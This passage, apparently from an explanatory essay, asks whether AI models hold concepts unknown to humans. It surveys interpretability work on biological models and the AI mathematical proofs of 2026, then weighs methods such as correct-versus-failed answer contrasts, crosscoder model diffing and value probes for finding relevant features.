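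*IdeaTaste* (2026) has the same limitation on a larger scale. It compares more than 90,000 research proposals from AI agents with the ideas that human research communities pursued in four areas, including code generation and world models. The agents fell well short of the communities, mostly because they found the right general directions but not the specific approaches. However, an agent would also be counted as missing if it proposed a better approach that everyone had overlooked.

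Experiments can answer some questions of taste if someone is willing to fund them. Two rival proposals can both be carried out and their results compared, as TasteVal does for small experiments. In ethics, if a model's answer to a question differed from almost everyone's, no measurement would show whether the answer was an insight or a mistake. An argument from the model might persuade people, but that wouldn't show the answer was right, because people can also be persuaded of things that are false.

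### Proteins, genomes and medical data

Some neural networks learn from data that no person composed, such as protein sequences, DNA and medical images. Studying them can show whether researchers are able to extract an unknown concept from a network, and biologists can often test that concept by experiment. This can't settle whether a model trained on human prose holds such concepts.

Medicine has one of the clearest examples of a model outperforming experts. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina with an AUC of 0.97, where guessing would give 0.5. Eye doctors had not known that the photographs contained this information, so speed and memory can't explain the network's advantage. But the score doesn't show what the network was responding to, so the result did not isolate a concept.

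Elana Simon and James Zou of Stanford University studied the internal activations of ESM-2, a model that Meta trained to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In a single layer, as many as 2,548 of these directions matched features that biologists had already labelled, such as the places where a protein binds to other molecules. One direction responded to the Nudix box, a short pattern shared by a family of enzymes. It also responded to a protein whose database entry did not mention the pattern, and a second database confirmed that the pattern was there. The direction had revealed a missing label, but biologists already knew the concept.

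Researchers found similar results in Evo 2, a model that the Arc Institute and its partners trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA. Some directions mark where the coding parts of genes begin and end, and another marks viral DNA that has become part of a bacterium's genome. Nobody had given the model these categories, but biologists had known about both for decades.

The nearest thing to a discovery came in January 2026 from two companies, Goodfire and Prima Mente. They examined a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood, and found that it relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments. Researchers already used fragment lengths to look for cancer, but the companies presented them as a new kind of marker for Alzheimer's. If the result holds up in larger groups of patients, people will have taken useful knowledge from a network's internals that they can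 use without the network. That knowledge would be a new connection between two familiar things, fragment length and the disease.

These successes depend on directions that people could match to something they already understood. A new concept would more likely be among the directions that match nothing known, but so would artefacts. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, cite several studies in which sparse autoencoders produced different dictionaries from one training run to the next, so an unexplained direction may not reappear when the autoencoder is retrained. If a direction responds to part of a protein, biologists can alter that part and measure whether the protein still works. An unexplained direction in a language model might respond to a few thousand paragraphs with no obvious connection, and it is much harder to design an experiment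 to show whether they have anything in common.

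## Do the AI proofs of 2026 contain ideas that mathematicians lacked?

Mathematics offers the best test so far of whether language models can produce ideas that people lacked, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct, leaving experts to judge whether its ideas are new. Many of the AI proofs of 2026 are written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. People still have to check that the problem was stated correctly, but the statement is usually short enough to read.

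OpenAI published the largest batch of AI proofs on 6 October 2026. *The Mathocalypse*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), counts 372 results in it, while Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) counts 377. The batch contained 722 manuscripts, which Xie's *What the Machine Invented* (2026) describes as forming 372 families of problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of sign errors and repaired 14, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). Six weeks later, Aaronson noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that several AI results without Lean proofs had needed retracting, but no results with Lean proofs had.

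### Known ideas in new places

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of 1, each inner point has four neighbours one unit away. With a spacing of 1/5, each has 12, because 5² equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than grids of this kind. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements that do much better.

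The model used algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the whole numbers. The problem already had some link with number theory, because the grids depend on which numbers are sums of two squares. But Quanta Magazine reports that nobody had successfully applied algebraic number theory to the problem before. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. Jacob Tsimerman called the construction "intimidating".

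People could soon use the idea themselves. They improved the result within weeks, and four mathematicians, including Thomas Bloom, applied related techniques to another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} gives seven different sums and nine different products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} gives ten sums and seven products. According to the conjecture, a large set can't have both few different sums and few different products. Bloom and his colleagues disproved a version for real numbers, but the version for whole numbers is still open.

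The October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis makes another new connection. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says that the number of primes up to x stays within roughly √x of its expected value. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and the hypothesis limits the error in that estimate to around 10¹². OpenAI's result allows an error of around x to the power 7/8, or 10²¹ for the same x. This bound is much weaker, but nobody had previously proved one with any fixed power below 1. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one.

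The proof works with the Möbius function, which is 0 for a number with a repeated prime factor. For other numbers, it is 1 if the number of prime factors is even and −1 if it is odd. Its values for 1 to 10 add up to −1. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to saying that this running total never grows much faster than √x. Xie describes how the proof limits it:

1. It places the sum in a large family of similar sums, each with different weights. A good bound on the family's average would control the original sum.
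2. It rewrites the family using Poisson summation, a standard way to express a sum through its frequencies. This produces quantities called cubic Gauss sums.
3. These sums are the coefficients of a function that Kubota and Patterson studied in the 1970s. The symmetry of that function turns the family into a simpler one, based on squares instead of sixth powers.
4. For the simpler family, mathematicians already had a strong enough bound on the average.

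Xie found no earlier use of that symmetry to control the Möbius function. The rest of the proof is mostly familiar, and part of it comes from work by Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology. Dunn called the proof a "surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". According to Quanta, mathematicians had long expected such a proof to require new concepts, but this one used only hidden connections between existing concepts.

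Xie found the same pattern in many of the 38 families surveyed:

| Problem | Older result that the proof borrowed | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a number has an odd or even number of prime factors, compared with its neighbour | Braverman's 2009 theorem on simple circuits | Computer science |
| How small the volume of a convex shape times the volume of its dual can be | Gross's 2019 map | Probability |
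| Whether one can take fair averages over a certain infinite group | Benyamini and Sternfeld's 1983 theorem on maps that move every point | Geometry of infinite-dimensional spaces |

Some of the apparent novelty may come from missing citations. A central mathematical device in a proof about electrically charged particles resembles one that Cheverry and Ibrahim published in 2025. OpenAI's summary of the model's reasoning cites them six times, but the paper containing the proof never mentions them. Xie's labels are also provisional, because an AI system read each proof and searched only part of the literature for precedents.

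### A new code for unique games

There is a stronger case that the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture contains a new idea. A unique game is a puzzle with many unknowns. Each rule links two of them, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. With values from 0 to 4, a rule might be "B is A plus 2, starting again from 0 after 4". If all the rules can hold at once, the puzzle is easy to solve, because a solver can try each value for one unknown and follow the rules from there.

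In 2002, Subhash Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes extremely hard when nearly all the rules, but not all, can hold at once. Even if some solution satisfies 99 per cent of them, finding one that satisfies 1 per cent should be NP-hard, provided that each unknown has enough possible values. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large class of problems, including many kinds of timetabling, for which nobody knows an efficient method. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximation is NP-hard.

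To prove this, one has to turn a problem known to be hard into a unique game, so that a good solution to the game reveals a solution to the original problem. Proofs of this kind use a code that represents each answer to the original problem as a large table. The table's entries become the game's unknowns, and the game's rules test whether the table encodes a single answer.

The long code is a standard way to encode an answer as a table. If there are three possible answers, the table has one entry for every string of three bits. In the table for the second answer, each entry is the second bit of its string, so the entry for 010 is 1 and the entry for 101 is 0. A noise test picks a random string, flips each bit with a probability of, say, 1 per cent, and checks that the table has the same entry for the original and altered strings. A table that encodes one answer passes 99 per cent of the time,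 because each entry depends on only one bit. With 101 possible answers, a table could instead record whether the number of 1s in each string is odd. Any single flip changes that, so this table passes only about 56 per cent of the time.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years, sent her first reactions to her husband, Aaronson, on the night of the release. She wrote that the proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built recursively and unlike the codes she knew, and called it "alien craziness".

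In Xie's account of the code, the entries in an honest table come from applying a fixed nonlinear rule to a much longer hidden string. The noise rarely changes the result of that rule, but it often changes the result of any sufficiently complex linear rule, such as the odd-or-even count. Majority vote is not the rule in the proof, but it illustrates the difference. With 101 bits and 1 per cent noise, the majority changes only about 5 per cent of the time, while the odd-or-even count changes 44 per cent of the time. Once the test has excluded the linear rules, an existing theorem by Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra applies unchanged. Xie labels the code new, rather than a new combination, but the proof uses it within a framework that people had already built.

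These judgements are less secure than those on the quasi-Riemann proof, which number theorists have worked through. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to follow without AI help, and used OpenAI's Astra model to gather the code's properties from claims scattered across it. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, mentions a more readable version that the computer scientist Lance Fortnow had Claude write. Moshkovitz also suspects that a more natural code might be enough, which would make the strange one unnecessary.

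Mathematicians were also inventing codes for this problem. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that on 11 September Minzer, a professor at MIT, heard rumours of OpenAI's proof. Three days later, he and two doctoral students posted an unfinished 95-page paper. According to Huxiu, they used a new code they had devised to prove a weaker result than OpenAI's, about 4-to-1 games, in which up to four values of one unknown can fit the same value of another.

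### Matrix multiplication without an algorithm

OpenAI's October release also improved the known bound on ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication. The best possible method for multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes roughly n^ω steps when n is large.

| Method or result | Exponent | Extra work when the tables double in size |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 8 times |
| Strassen's 1969 method | 2.81 | 7 times |
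| AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications, repeated | 2.79 | 6.9 times |
| Best bound before October 2026 | About 2.37 | 5.2 times |
| OpenAI's proof | 2.25 | 4.8 times |

Aaronson says that the proof takes a completely different approach from earlier records. Unlike Strassen or AlphaEvolve, it gives no method for multiplying matrices. It relies on Strassen's theory of the asymptotic spectrum, a set of scales that each assign a number to a computing task. For very large versions of the task, the amount of computation needed depends on the largest number that any scale assigns to it. The proof shows that no scale can assign matrix multiplication a number higher than the one for an exponent of 9/4, so faster methods must exist even though nobody has written one down.

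Xie considers this a new way to bound ω, but adds that the argument follows a template that Alman and Li published earlier in 2026, which the manuscript doesn't cite. Strassen developed the theory of the spectrum, so this looks more like a new use of an old framework than a new concept.

On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can beat 9/4, which settles the value of ω. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that many colleagues had been confident that ω was 2. He had never expected a proof that ω is above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. The lower bound may contain a more surprising idea than the October result, but his surprise is about how hard the problem seemed. He thinks understanding the new solutions could take years.

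### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation of it. They released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that it passed all of Rubinstein's checks by the next day, including one with a second, independently written checker. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. This is under 0.5 per cent of the original length, so most of the first version can't have been essential ideas.

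The proof builds on an argument that Sergei Stepanov used in the 1960s for a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Stepanov wanted an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation in a finite number system, so he built a polynomial that was zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats. If the zero at each solution is repeated ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions. Repeated zeros had no obvious counterpart for ordinary whole numbers. The new proof gets a similar effect from a long chain of theta lifts, an established operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge had been looking for a counterpart to Stepanov's argument, and Claude proposed making the chain about √x steps long.

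Baiying Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, shows why the length matters. The proof estimates the volume of a shape built from these functions in two ways. Per dimension, and leaving out a smaller error term, the logarithm of the volume is at least A − 3L and at most A − mR + L. Here A is a common size, L is an allowance for errors, m is the number of lifts, and R measures how far a weighted count of primes up to x exceeds its expected value. Putting the two estimates together gives

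A − 3L ≤ A − mR + L

R ≤ 4L / m

A longer chain therefore forces the excess of primes to be smaller. When x is a million, the chain has 1,024 lifts. Most of Liu's roughly 700 pages prove the two estimates. The result limits the excess only from above, but *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, explains that the full hypothesis follows from this one-sided bound by well-understood analysis.

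Liu relies only on results from the existing literature and does not refer to the Lean code. This is the best evidence that the proof needs no new foundational theory, though hundreds of pages of argument could still contain new ideas. Shorter accounts are incomplete. Rubinstein's 265-page guide relies on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright, and *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) omits the proof of the central arithmetic bound. Mathematicians are still learning the argument. Hundreds of them attended a talk on it by the number theorist Jack Thorne in Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

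In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) suggests that the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's move 37. The proof was similarly surprising, but it spells out every step, whereas move 37 came with no explanation. So far, its strategy looks like a new connection between Stepanov's argument and theta lifts. That assessment would have to change if mathematicians found that they couldn't use the chain of steps without first learning some intermediate idea that has no familiar description.

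### Did any of the proofs need a new theory?

In October, Gasarch wrote that AI was combining known ideas and that current models probably couldn't come up with new ones. Xie reached a milder conclusion, listing many new devices but no new foundational theory on the scale of the largest modern frameworks in geometry and number theory.

The November proofs mostly support Xie. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture, which concerns the permanent, a close relative of the determinant. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A short series of additions and multiplications can compute even a large determinant, but Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that no comparably short series can compute a large permanent.

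Neither proof uses geometric complexity theory, a research programme that mathematicians developed to attack this kind of question. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that, on first impression, both proofs seem to start with a difficult "compression" step and finish with diagonalisation. Diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor made famous in the nineteenth century, takes a list of sequences and builds a new one that differs from the first sequence in its first place, from the second in its second place, and so on. Any new idea is therefore probably in the compression step.

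Gasarch's view is harder to defend if it means that models have no new ideas of any kind. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for choosing the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Experts had sought such a method for decades. The three researchers say that AI generated the main ideas entirely, and that their own work was to check and simplify them.

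Most human proofs would also fail the standard of introducing a new theory, since mathematicians usually solve problems by combining existing theories with a few new devices. The companies mostly gave their models problems that people had already posed. Many new theories begin when someone defines a new object or asks a different question, so success on famous conjectures is a poor test of whether a model could invent a theory.

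Expert expectations are not a good guide to novelty either. Experts thought that proving the quasi-Riemann hypothesis would need new concepts, but it didn't. A proof can therefore astonish experts without containing any concept they lack. Experts have also examined only a small sample of prominent AI proofs. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, a post about an AI proof of a conjecture on the limits of quantum computers, Aaronson (2026) says that he can't possibly write about every major result.

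### A strange construction or a reusable concept?

A construction can be new without offering much of a new concept. In July, Anthropic's Fable model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, the claim that certain systems of polynomials can always be reversed by other polynomials. Anyone can check the counterexample, but it doesn't necessarily help with other problems. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, the mathematician Terence Tao then began looking for an idea behind it.

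Sometimes mathematicians were held back by a false belief rather than a missing concept. Quanta Magazine describes an object found by AI that an influential 1996 paper had said couldn't exist. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong, and one of them expects the object to lead to a "little bit of a zoo" of related ones. If that happens, the object will be more like a concept, because people will be using it as a pattern.

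Several ideas from the AI proofs have already proved useful elsewhere:

- In August, a research version of Claude raised the proven share of certain solutions, or zeros, that satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Anthropic says that it drew on decades of earlier research. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites two later papers, one with a new proof that the share exceeds two thirds and one that raises it to 67.35 per cent.
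- One October proof limits what a circuit with three layers of logic gates can compute. It fixes some of the inputs at random, then rewrites a long logical formula as a weighted sum of simpler ones, in which some weights can be negative. Xie reports extending the result to circuits with any fixed number of layers.
- On 29 November, Liu and the company AxiomMath each released a proof that applies the chain of theta lifts to relatives of the Riemann hypothesis in larger number systems.

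These ideas count as concepts because they have helped with other problems. AI systems assisted with some of that later work, so not all of it shows that people have learned the ideas. Most of the ideas can be described fairly briefly in terms that specialists already know, which makes them new connections or techniques rather than wholly new concepts.

The unique games code is the best candidate for a new concept. Its purpose can be described briefly as a rule that noise rarely disturbs, although noise does disturb the linear alternatives. But a specialist couldn't build the code from that description, just as chess players couldn't tell from the description of the bishop puzzle when to make the move. The case for a new concept will be much stronger if researchers find other uses for the code and still need a long explanation to apply it. If they replace it with a simpler code, it will look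 like an ingenious workaround for a problem that had a more natural solution.

### In the proof or in the weights?

As with AlphaEvolve's programs, an idea in a proof may have come from a long search, and the model's weights may have contained only the skills needed to find it. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge did part of the search himself.

A quick success is somewhat better evidence that the idea was easy to find. In July, someone told GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a publicly available model, to spend at least eight hours on the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that if cutting any one link leaves a network connected, some collection of loops uses every link exactly twice. On a cube, the outlines of the six faces use each of the 12 edges twice. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that the model returned a proof after one hour. But an hour allows a great deal of searching, especially if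 many copies work at once.

Anthropic and OpenAI released similar proofs about the permanent on the same day, Anthropic's first. The similarity could come from shared human sources or from one company seeing the other's work, so it does not necessarily show that the companies' models hold the same idea.

A more direct test is whether the model uses the idea unprompted on other problems, and does worse when researchers suppress the idea in its activations. They would need a version of the model from before the proof came out, because a later one might have been trained on the proof. Outsiders could already run the first part of the test on a public model, such as the version of Astra that Khanna and his colleagues used, but only the companies can run it on the unreleased models behind many of the other proofs.

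The proofs could also leave out concepts that the models hold. A finished proof records the steps that worked, but usually not how the model chose which steps to try. If a model has a sense of which theorem to borrow from a distant field, like AlphaZero's sense of which move to play, that sense could be a concept unknown to humans even when every idea in the proof is old. Reading the Lean code would not reveal it, because the code records only why each step is valid.

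## What could show which of a model's concepts matter?

While a language model works on a problem about prime numbers, its activations also represent what language the question is in, how polite it is and how many characters fit on the line. Few of these features affect whether the answer is right. Researchers looking for a concept unknown to humans need a relevance signal to identify the features that affect the answer's correctness.

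Schut and colleagues got theirs from AlphaZero's search, which supplied better and worse lines of play from the same position. Written answers are much harder to compare:

| Chess lines from AlphaZero | Answers from a language model |
|---|---|
| The rules fix which moves are legal | Almost any token can come next, and no rule marks where one step ends |
| Both lines can be compared after the same number of moves | One answer may be finished while another is still restating the question |
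| The network estimates the value of every position | An automatic check usually grades only the final answer, if there is a check at all |
| Every position has the same format | Answers to one question differ in length, tone and layout |

### Correct answers against failed ones

The simplest substitute is to sample many answers to one question, check them, and compare the activations of the correct answers with those of the failed ones. Since the question is the same, its topic and difficulty can't explain the difference. AlphaZero's convex program would then become:

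minimise ‖v‖₁ + c × (sum of all s)

subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ + 1 − s, with s ≥ 0, for every pair of a correct and a failed answer to the same question

and v · d = 0 for every direction d that tracks length or style

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are a layer's average activations over a correct and a failed answer. Averaging removes the need to match the answers step by step, but it also makes a concept that matters at only one point harder to detect. The 1 is the same minimum gap as in the chess example. Each pair has its own allowance s for falling short of that gap, because some correct answers are lucky guesses and some failed ones contain a good idea but also a mistake. The number c sets how heavily these shortfalls are penalized.

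The last line has no counterpart in the chess version, and a small example shows why it is needed. Suppose a layer has three numbers, and two correct and two failed answers give these averages:

| Answer | Checks for double counting | Length | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Correct | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Failed | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Failed | 1 | 6 | 3 |

Subtracting each failed answer from each correct one gives four differences, (1, −4, 1), (1, −5, 0), (2, −3, −1) and (2, −4, −2). Two vectors give a gap of at least 1 in all four pairs: (1, 0, 0), which measures the useful check, and (0, −1/3, 0), which measures only the answer's shortness. The second has an L1 norm a third as large, so without the last line the program selects it. The program selects for the largest difference, whether or not that difference helped. If researchers add the length direction, d = (0, 1, 0), the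 second entry of v must be zero and the program returns (1, 0, 0).

A model's correct and failed answers can differ greatly in length. *ShorterBetter* (2025) describes a test in which two small reasoning models each answered 150 maths problems ten times. On problems that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, its failed answers averaged over 5,500 tokens longer than its correct ones. A constraint that removes length as a confound could also remove part of the concept, because a good idea often makes a solution shorter. Comparing only answers of similar length would be a useful second check.

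Four answers are far too few for a real layer, so to pass a real test the vector must also separate answers to questions that weren't used to find it.

### What these comparisons have found

Nobody appears to have run this program on a language model, but researchers have tried simpler versions of the same contrast. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 3 million weights to play Countdown and write out its search, including each return to an earlier state. By the end of an attempt, a linear probe on the model's activations distinguished correct attempts from failed ones with an AUC of about 0.94. The probes' performance over the course of an attempt was almost the same when the researchers left out attempts with more than eight returns, so unusually long searches were not the main reason the probes worked.

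Adding the resulting directions to the model's activations hardly helped. In the best results for attention heads, steering corrected five of 256 answers but made three or four correct ones wrong. Steering all 22 heads with the probe's directions corrected three answers and made seven wrong. Even vectors optimised to make a correct final answer more likely gave no consistent gain. The model's activations evidently contain information about whether the search is going well, but altering those activations did not reliably improve its answers.

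The team also labelled each state by whether the target was still reachable. One of the paper's examples wrongly treats 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450 as a dead end for a target of 425, although 450 − 3 × 10 + 50 ÷ 10 = 425. If the labels contain similar mistakes, the results for reachability are less reliable, though the labels for final answers don't depend on reachability.

Larger models give mixed results. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines points where a model had proposed an answer and another attempt at the same question had ended differently. Lowering the model's confidence made it slightly more likely to recover from a wrong answer, while raising it left overall accuracy almost unchanged. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) is more encouraging. Its steering vectors come from 700 correct and 700 incorrect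 solutions, chosen from 875 of each by how the answer's tokens draw on the earlier reasoning. They worked better than vectors from unfiltered solutions. But, as in GRPO training, questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong are no use, and one strong model made so few mistakes on primary-school maths that the researchers had trouble collecting enough failures.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* suggests a quick way to spot a poor candidate before testing it. Across 36 behaviours, steering was more reliable when the differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions. In the toy example, length differs in the same way across all four pairs, so this check alone would not have revealed the confound.

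All these attempts looked for something general, such as correctness or confidence. A concept like the one behind AlphaZero's bishop move would help with only some problems, and averaging over every kind of question could hide it. Schut and colleagues fitted a vector to a single position and searched for other positions where it applied. No one has tried the equivalent on language models, which would be to fit one vector per question and look for other questions where it also separates right answers from wrong ones.

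### Before and after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so whatever it strengthens inside a model may be relevant to them. Comparing two versions of a model in this way is called model diffing. Researchers often use a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features for both models. Each feature has a single strength for a given token but a separate vector for rebuilding each model's activations. The relative size of these vectors shows which model the feature belongs to:

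trained model's share = (norm of its vector) / (sum of both norms)

If the norms are 3 for the trained model and 1 for the base model, the share is 0.75. A share near 0.5 means that both models have the feature, and a share near 1 means that only the trained model has it.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two Qwen models in two ways on the same data. Training on written solutions produced many features with a share above 0.8, while reinforcement learning produced very few, and most features stayed near 0.5. If the crosscoders were reliable, this would suggest that reinforcement learning mostly changes how much a model uses the features it already has.

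They then looked for relevant features using the questions that the trained model answered correctly and the base model did not. They kept the features that were much more active in the trained model on these questions in all five general-knowledge tasks, which left 50 features for one model and 16 for the other. Switching these features off made the trained models fail 14 to 46 per cent of the questions, depending on the model and task. Setting them to a high value in the base models corrected 12 to 56 per cent of their answers.

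These figures probably overstate the features' importance. The researchers selected questions that the trained model got right and the base model got wrong, so any disturbance could only lower the trained model's score and raise the base model's. The questions are multiple-choice, mostly with four or five options, so random guessing would have corrected 20 to 25 per cent of the base model's answers. Only the larger gains are clearly above that. Disturbing the same number of random features would be a fairer baseline. Requiring a feature to matter in every task also excludes any concept that helps with only one kind of problem.

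Style is a serious confound here too. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on borrowing a trained model's tokens, the trained model used "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. The trained model's answers were also twice as long, averaging 6,504 tokens against 3,248. A crosscoder could easily pick up these differences in style.

The trained model's answers are longer than the base model's, but correct answers tend to be shorter than failed ones from the same model. If both patterns hold for the models being studied, a feature that is stronger both in correct answers and after training is unlikely to measure length alone.

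Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, isolated the features behind these habits. They trained a small add-on for each layer of a base model to reproduce how fine-tuning had changed part of its computation. The main fine-tuned model they studied had learned from a stronger model's written solutions rather than by reinforcement learning. About 48 per cent of the add-ons' features concerned general language, 37 per cent technical subjects and 9 per cent the typical behaviour of reasoning models. Relative to their effect on accuracy, the features for reasoning behaviour affected answer length much more than the technical ones did. Removing 5,600 features linked to hesitation, about 2.5 per cent of the total, cut answer length by more than half. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four tests and fell from 26 to 20 per cent on the other.

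Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to reproduce the difference between the base model and the trained model with a small set of vectors. They sorted the trained model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning and found a vector that produced each kind in the base model. The base model then wrote the answers, while the trained model's activations determined which vector to add and when. For models trained by reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76 per cent of the performance gap, with vectors added at roughly 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. For models that had learned from written solutions, it recovered 11 per cent.

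The kinds of reasoning are unlikely to be new concepts, because people can describe them. The rule for when to use each kind is more interesting, because much of the effect depends on it and it is still hidden in the trained model's activations. AlphaZero also seems to differ from people mainly in when it treats an idea as relevant. Researchers could look for a concept in that rule by comparing when the same vector helps and when it does not, but nobody appears to have done so.

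Crosscoders also miss features. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a test on ten models fine-tuned to behave in particular ways. Its new method found relevant features in all ten, while three older methods found them in four to six. The small number of new features that Shi and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning creates few. Crosscoders can work well when a change is large and already known, and *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) traces one such change to a single feature.

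### Where a stronger model disagrees with a weaker one

Researchers could take two versions of a language model from a single training run and keep the questions that only the later version answers correctly. These questions would be the closest equivalent to the positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The candidates for concepts that matter would be features that are active in the later version on these questions, but not on similar questions that both versions can answer.

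*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) provides a tool for comparing unrelated models. The researchers used crosscoders to compare Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. They trained each crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from ordinary web text and chat logs. Such a comparison can show that two models differ, but it gives no reason to think that a difference makes one of them better. Unrelated models also differ in training data, company policy and style.

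Even two versions of the same model may disagree because the later one has learned a fact, such as the date of a treaty. Using questions that supply all the facts needed to answer them would reduce this problem. No one has yet searched for unknown concepts using only checked disagreements between a stronger and a weaker language model, apart from comparisons like Shi and colleagues', where the models differed by reinforcement learning.

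### Estimating value partway through an answer

Researchers can replace AlphaZero's value estimate with one for language models by stopping a model's answer at the end of a paragraph, letting the model finish it many times, and calculating the fraction of continuations that succeed. If two of eight continuations succeed when starting before a paragraph and six of eight succeed when starting after it, the paragraph raised the estimated value from 0.25 to 0.75.

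Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, used changes of this kind to train a probe on the activations at each paragraph, keeping only changes larger than 0.3. The models then wrote four possible next steps at a time and continued with the one the probe scored highest. Across three models, average accuracy on a set of maths problems was 72.3 per cent with the probe and 66.1 per cent when the step was chosen at random. The probe's scores therefore contained useful information about individual steps.

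The same researchers trained another probe to predict success before the model had written anything. Fewer than 1 per cent of the numbers in a layer were enough for this prediction. But the probe's average AUC was only 0.67, and predicting from question length alone gave 0.62. For one of the four models, question length was the better predictor on both sets of problems.

Setting the most important 1 per cent of these numbers to zero in a single layer cut one model's accuracy from 75 to 20 per cent on average, while zeroing randomly chosen ones had little effect. This may exaggerate the numbers' connection with value because, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, some of those selected may be unusually large for other reasons, and removing them could damage the model in many ways.

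Like a correctness direction, a value estimate indicates whether an answer is going well but not why. It could still provide the kind of comparison that search provided in chess. Researchers could stop at a turning point in an answer, sample several next paragraphs and estimate the value after each one. The better and worse paragraphs would follow the same text, and researchers could choose pairs of the same length. Nobody appears to have used this method to extract an unknown concept.

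This would take a lot of compute. With eight completions at each point and a success rate near one half, a difference of 0.3 between two points is only slightly more than one standard error. With 32 completions at each point, it is more than two standard errors, but comparing four paragraphs then takes 128 completions. The estimate also depends on what the model can do next, so a brilliant step gets a low value if the model can't follow it up.

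A process reward model, trained to score individual steps, would take much less compute to run. But if it learned from people's ratings, it could give low scores to the unfamiliar steps that the search is meant to find. Training it on whether steps eventually lead to success avoids this, though it may still learn to reward steps that only look confident.

### Tracing a correct answer back to its causes

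Attribution starts from a result and estimates how much each feature contributed to it. A common approximation is

contribution ≈ feature's strength × effect of a small increase in it

The effect could be the change in the log-odds of the right answer over a wrong one per unit of the feature's strength. A feature with a strength of 3 and an effect of 0.2 contributes 0.6, while one with a strength of 0.5 and an effect of 2 contributes 1. The weaker feature matters more, but a search for the strongest features would miss it.

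The work on addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku used this kind of tracing to explain an answer of a few tokens. In a long solution, the final token usually copies a number from the line above, and the decisive idea may be thousands of tokens earlier. It would therefore be better to start the tracing from a paragraph that raised the estimated value.

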